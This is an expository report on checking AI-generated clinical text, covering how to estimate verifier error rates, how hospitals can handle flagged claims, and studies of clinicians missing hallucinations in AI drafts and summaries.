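In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, two audiologists rescored 50 of the 804 grades that Claude Opus 4.5 had given to other models' answers, without seeing Claude's grades. The sample had roughly equal numbers of A, B, C and D grades, although the full set did not. This is a good way to make sure that rare grades get checked, but the sample's raw agreement rate has to be adjusted for the full set's mix of grades before it can be used to estimate the rate for all 804.

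The interval shows how precise each estimate is. In the example with 10,000 sentences, the share of correct sentences flagged is about 5%, with an interval of 4.6% to 5.3%. The share of errors missed is about 11%, but it could be anywhere from almost zero to 40%, because the estimate depends on a single error found among the 600 accepted sentences. Both intervals would be wider if the calculation accounted for some sentences coming from the same note.

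Labeling 3,000 accepted sentences and finding five errors would narrow the range for the share of errors missed to about 4% to 22%. At the VeriFact clinicians' pace of 2.4 minutes per verdict, this would take each clinician 120 hours. Clinicians could label fewer claims if a second verifier rechecked the accepted ones first. They would then label every claim it disputed and a random sample of the rest. The cardiology audit did something similar, and the method works as long as each group gets its own weight in the estimate.

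## What is done with a flagged claim

A hospital has five main options for handling a flagged claim, apart from automatic rewriting, which can turn a correct claim into an error.

| Response to a flag | If the flag is a false alarm | If the verifier missed an error |
|---|---|---|
| Show the claim to the reader with the evidence | The reader spends time on a correct claim and may take later flags less seriously | The error reaches a reader who may assume that unflagged text is safe |
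| Hold the text back | A correct text arrives late | The text goes out with the error in it |
| Send the claim to a separate reviewer | The reviewer loses time | The reviewer never sees the error |
| Pass the claim to a stronger model | The model may dismiss the flag, at a small cost | The error gets through, unless the model also rechecks accepted claims |
| Count it for monitoring | The measured error rate is too high | The measured error rate is too low |

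With monitoring alone, even the errors that the verifier catches stay in the text.

Holding text back is practical only if the verifier raises very few false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences, as in the previous section. If false alarms fall at random, an error-free note of 29 sentences has a 77% chance (1 − 0.95²⁹) of getting at least one. A hospital that held every flagged note would delay most of its correct ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would still delay a quarter of them. Holding notes is more practical if the hospital does it only for a few dangerous kinds of claim, such as doses and allergies.

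### What clinicians catch without flags

Flags are most useful when clinicians would otherwise miss the errors, and several studies suggest that they often do. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians working through simulated encounters detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. About one in eight found none, and detection did not improve when the stakes were higher.

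When Biro and colleagues (2025) gave more experienced physicians AI-drafted replies to patients, some with planted errors, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

In a pediatric emergency department trial, clinicians caught some kinds of AI error far more often than others (Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, preprint posted in October). The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to a discharge document assembled from standard templates or one drafted by a language model and edited by a clinician. They analyzed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of its 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). The numbers are small, but the difference is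 too large to put down to chance.

A doctor who has just seen the child can easily spot an invented symptom but may miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because it can look like ordinary medical language. "RA", for instance, can mean room air or rheumatoid arthritis. A verifier might not help much, because it could find "RA" in the record and accept either meaning. The reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, so the missed errors seem to have been fairly minor.

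How much someone edits a draft is a poor guide to how carefully they checked it. Clinicians in the emergency trial edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts but left most of the wrong expansions in place. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that in a pilot covering 100 admissions, residents changed a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, yet senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI versions. The residents may have trusted the polished drafts too much, or the drafts may have needed fewer style edits.

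### Whether flags would help

None of these studies gave clinicians the same text with and without a verifier's flags, so they can't show whether flags improve detection, how much time they add, or whether readers stop checking unflagged text.

A rough calculation shows why the last question matters. Suppose a verifier flags 60% of errors and the clinician corrects every flagged error. The next table compares a clinician who reads the rest of the text as carefully as before with one who reads only the flagged claims. It assumes that the errors the verifier misses are no harder for a person to find than the ones it flags.

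| Errors the clinician catches without flags | With flags, still reading everything | With flags, reading only flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (junior clinicians) | 66% | 60% |
| 27% (wrong expansions in the emergency trial) | 71% | 60% |
| 82% (unsupported additions in the emergency trial) | 93% | 60% |

Flags would help an inattentive reader either way. A careful reader who came to rely on them would catch fewer errors than before.

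Overreliance of this kind is plausible. Ashoo also describes a randomized trial of physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received error-prone model responses were 76% accurate, compared with 90% in the control group, and access to standard medical resources didn't remove the effect. A missing flag is a weaker signal than an explicit recommendation, so the effect on readers of flagged text could be smaller.

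Warnings from a model can also improve clinicians' work. In the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a model raised alerts about clinicians' own decisions. Experts reviewed 2,000 encounters and found that the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the model's assistance (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). But clinicians may respond differently to a warning about a sentence that a model wrote.

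The evidence on showing sources is better. Duke University's Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record, links every claim to the passage behind it, whether or not a verifier has flagged it. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 staff members complete realistic tasks with Scout or with the record alone. Scout cut the average time from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes, and blinded physicians rated the results about equally accurate. The participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, perhaps because they felt less sure of text they hadn't put together themselves.

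Duke developed Scout and ran the trial. The trial compared using Scout with doing the task without AI, so it doesn't show how much the linked passages contributed to speed or accuracy.

A flag needs to come with its evidence, because reviewing AI drafts may save too little time for clinicians to search the record themselves. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 physicians wrote discharge summaries for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished each summary an average of 59 seconds sooner than those who started from scratch, but the interval around that average ran from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost. The clinicians in the VeriFact study took about 2.4 minutes per verdict when they had to search the record themselves. At that pace, checking a single flag would take longer than the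 average time saved.

### Choosing what to send to a person

A hospital can save clinicians' time by sending them only the most doubtful claims. Disagreement between two verifiers looks like a good way to find these. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, 27.3% of the accepted claims that a second verifier disputed were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the other accepted claims. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is wide, from 9.7% to 56.6%.

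If these rates are accurate, human review would be quite efficient. The second verifier would dispute about 523 of the 14,274 accepted claims, and about 143 of those claims would be wrong. A person reading only the disputed claims would find an error in roughly one of every four, compared with about one in 32 among accepted claims chosen at random. Reviewing the disputed claims at 2.4 minutes each would take 21 hours for all 1,920 answers, or about 40 seconds per answer.

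That would still miss about two-thirds of the estimated 452 accepted errors. Of the two errors the second verifier didn't dispute, it had marked one "unverifiable", so also sending the reviewer claims with that label might find more errors. The reviewer would then have more to read, though the study doesn't show how much more.

VERGE, the note-labeling system described earlier, sends a label to a person only if its correction loop can't resolve it. The verifier flagged 367 of 4,033 labels (9.1%), and the loop resolved 306 of them, changing 80 and keeping 226. The remaining 61 (1.5% of all labels) went to a person, 59 because the label was still switching back and forth after five rounds and two because of processing errors. Hooman and colleagues don't report what the human reviewers decided.

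A referral rate of 1.5% keeps the workload low, but VERGE's final precision and recall imply about 297 wrong labels, of which 88 marked an absent finding as present and 209 marked a present finding as absent. Even if all 61 referred labels were wrong, nearly four-fifths of the errors never reached a person.

Hooman and colleagues also tried using the model's uncertainty to find missed symptoms. They picked out 571 "absent" labels for which the model was uncertain between yes and no. Only 53 of these (9.3%) were wrong, not much higher than the error rate of roughly 6% for all "absent" labels. A targeted second look recovered five of the 53 missed findings but introduced 35 new false positives.

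Jev's confidence was a similarly poor guide when Do Rosario and Atef used it to choose claims for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks all differed, but disagreement between two models looks more promising than one model's low confidence.

### Counting errors in hospital summaries

Stanford uses a verifier for monitoring only. Its ChatEHR system lets staff ask questions about a patient's record in a chat window, and summaries are one of the most common requests. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) applied a method adapted from VeriFact to a 10% sample of conversations from September 9 to December 1, 2025. In 719 summaries, they found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim.

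If the sample was typical, users received more than 16,000 such claims in those 12 weeks, none of them flagged. In its training video, Stanford stresses that users must verify the answers themselves. Users can also rate an answer, but only about 5% do, and they can't report an error they haven't noticed.

Monitoring can still show what kinds of errors to expect. When the Stanford team manually reviewed results from an earlier pilot, most errors were mistakes in the order of events, confused lab values or vital signs, actions credited to the wrong person, or misreadings of the overall care plan. A hospital could cover these errors in its training or write stricter checks for them.

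The error count may be far off, as Duke found when it monitored Scout with a similar method. The judge, GPT-4.1, flagged 51 claims in 70 outputs as unsupported. Gao and colleagues then checked all 187 claims from five patients' outputs by hand. The 170 claims that the judge had accepted were all correct, but 11 of its 17 flags were false alarms, so its count in that sample was nearly three times the true number of unsupported claims. Two of the six correctly flagged claims were factually true but lacked a proper citation.

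A judge that consistently overcounts unsupported claims can still be useful for monitoring, because a sudden rise in its count after a software update would be a warning. Duke plans to rerun its judge when prompts or models change and compare the outputs with a growing set of clinician-checked cases. However, the raw count shouldn't be published as an error rate without correcting for false alarms.

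Mount Sinai's figures need similar care. In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a summary tool from Epic, a major health record software supplier, across seven hospitals. Their automated detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts from 671 summaries, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). That is about seven flags per summary, three times Stanford's count. However, the two teams used different detectors and may have split the summaries differently.

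The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts. If it disagrees with them equally often on other facts, the true error rate could be as low as 8.7%, if all the disagreements are false alarms, or as high as 14.8%, if all are missed errors. The uncertainty is greater than this range suggests because the 295 facts came from only five summaries. Yesil Science treats every flagged fact as fabricated, which this evidence does not justify.

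Of the clinicians who used the tool, 97.8% found it easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its summaries with little checking. Their caution was reasonable, since the tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

### Checks in commercial products

Some AI scribe companies have their own systems for grading unsupported claims. Under its internal guidelines, Abridge rates each claim for support and severity. Support ranges from directly supported, through reasonable and questionable inferences, to unmentioned or contradicted. Severity is minimal, moderate or major. For example, writing "Patient denies chest pain" when the patient reported it is a clear contradiction with implications for care.

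Grading claims for both support and severity lets a system treat flags differently. An AI scribe could hold back a note with a major contradiction, show the doctor a questionable inference, and only count a minor one. But the verifier then has to judge severity as well as support, and a serious error graded as minor would get through almost as easily as one the verifier missed.

In November 2026, the medical reference company MDCalc launched CrossCover, which sits between clinicians and whatever AI tool they use to answer clinical questions. CrossCover first removes from the question any details that could identify the patient. A feature called CrossCheck then compares the AI's answer with established medical evidence. *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026) gives no figures for how many errors CrossCheck catches or how often it flags correct advice. A hospital considering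 CrossCover would need both figures, along with a trial of what clinicians do when CrossCheck flags nothing.
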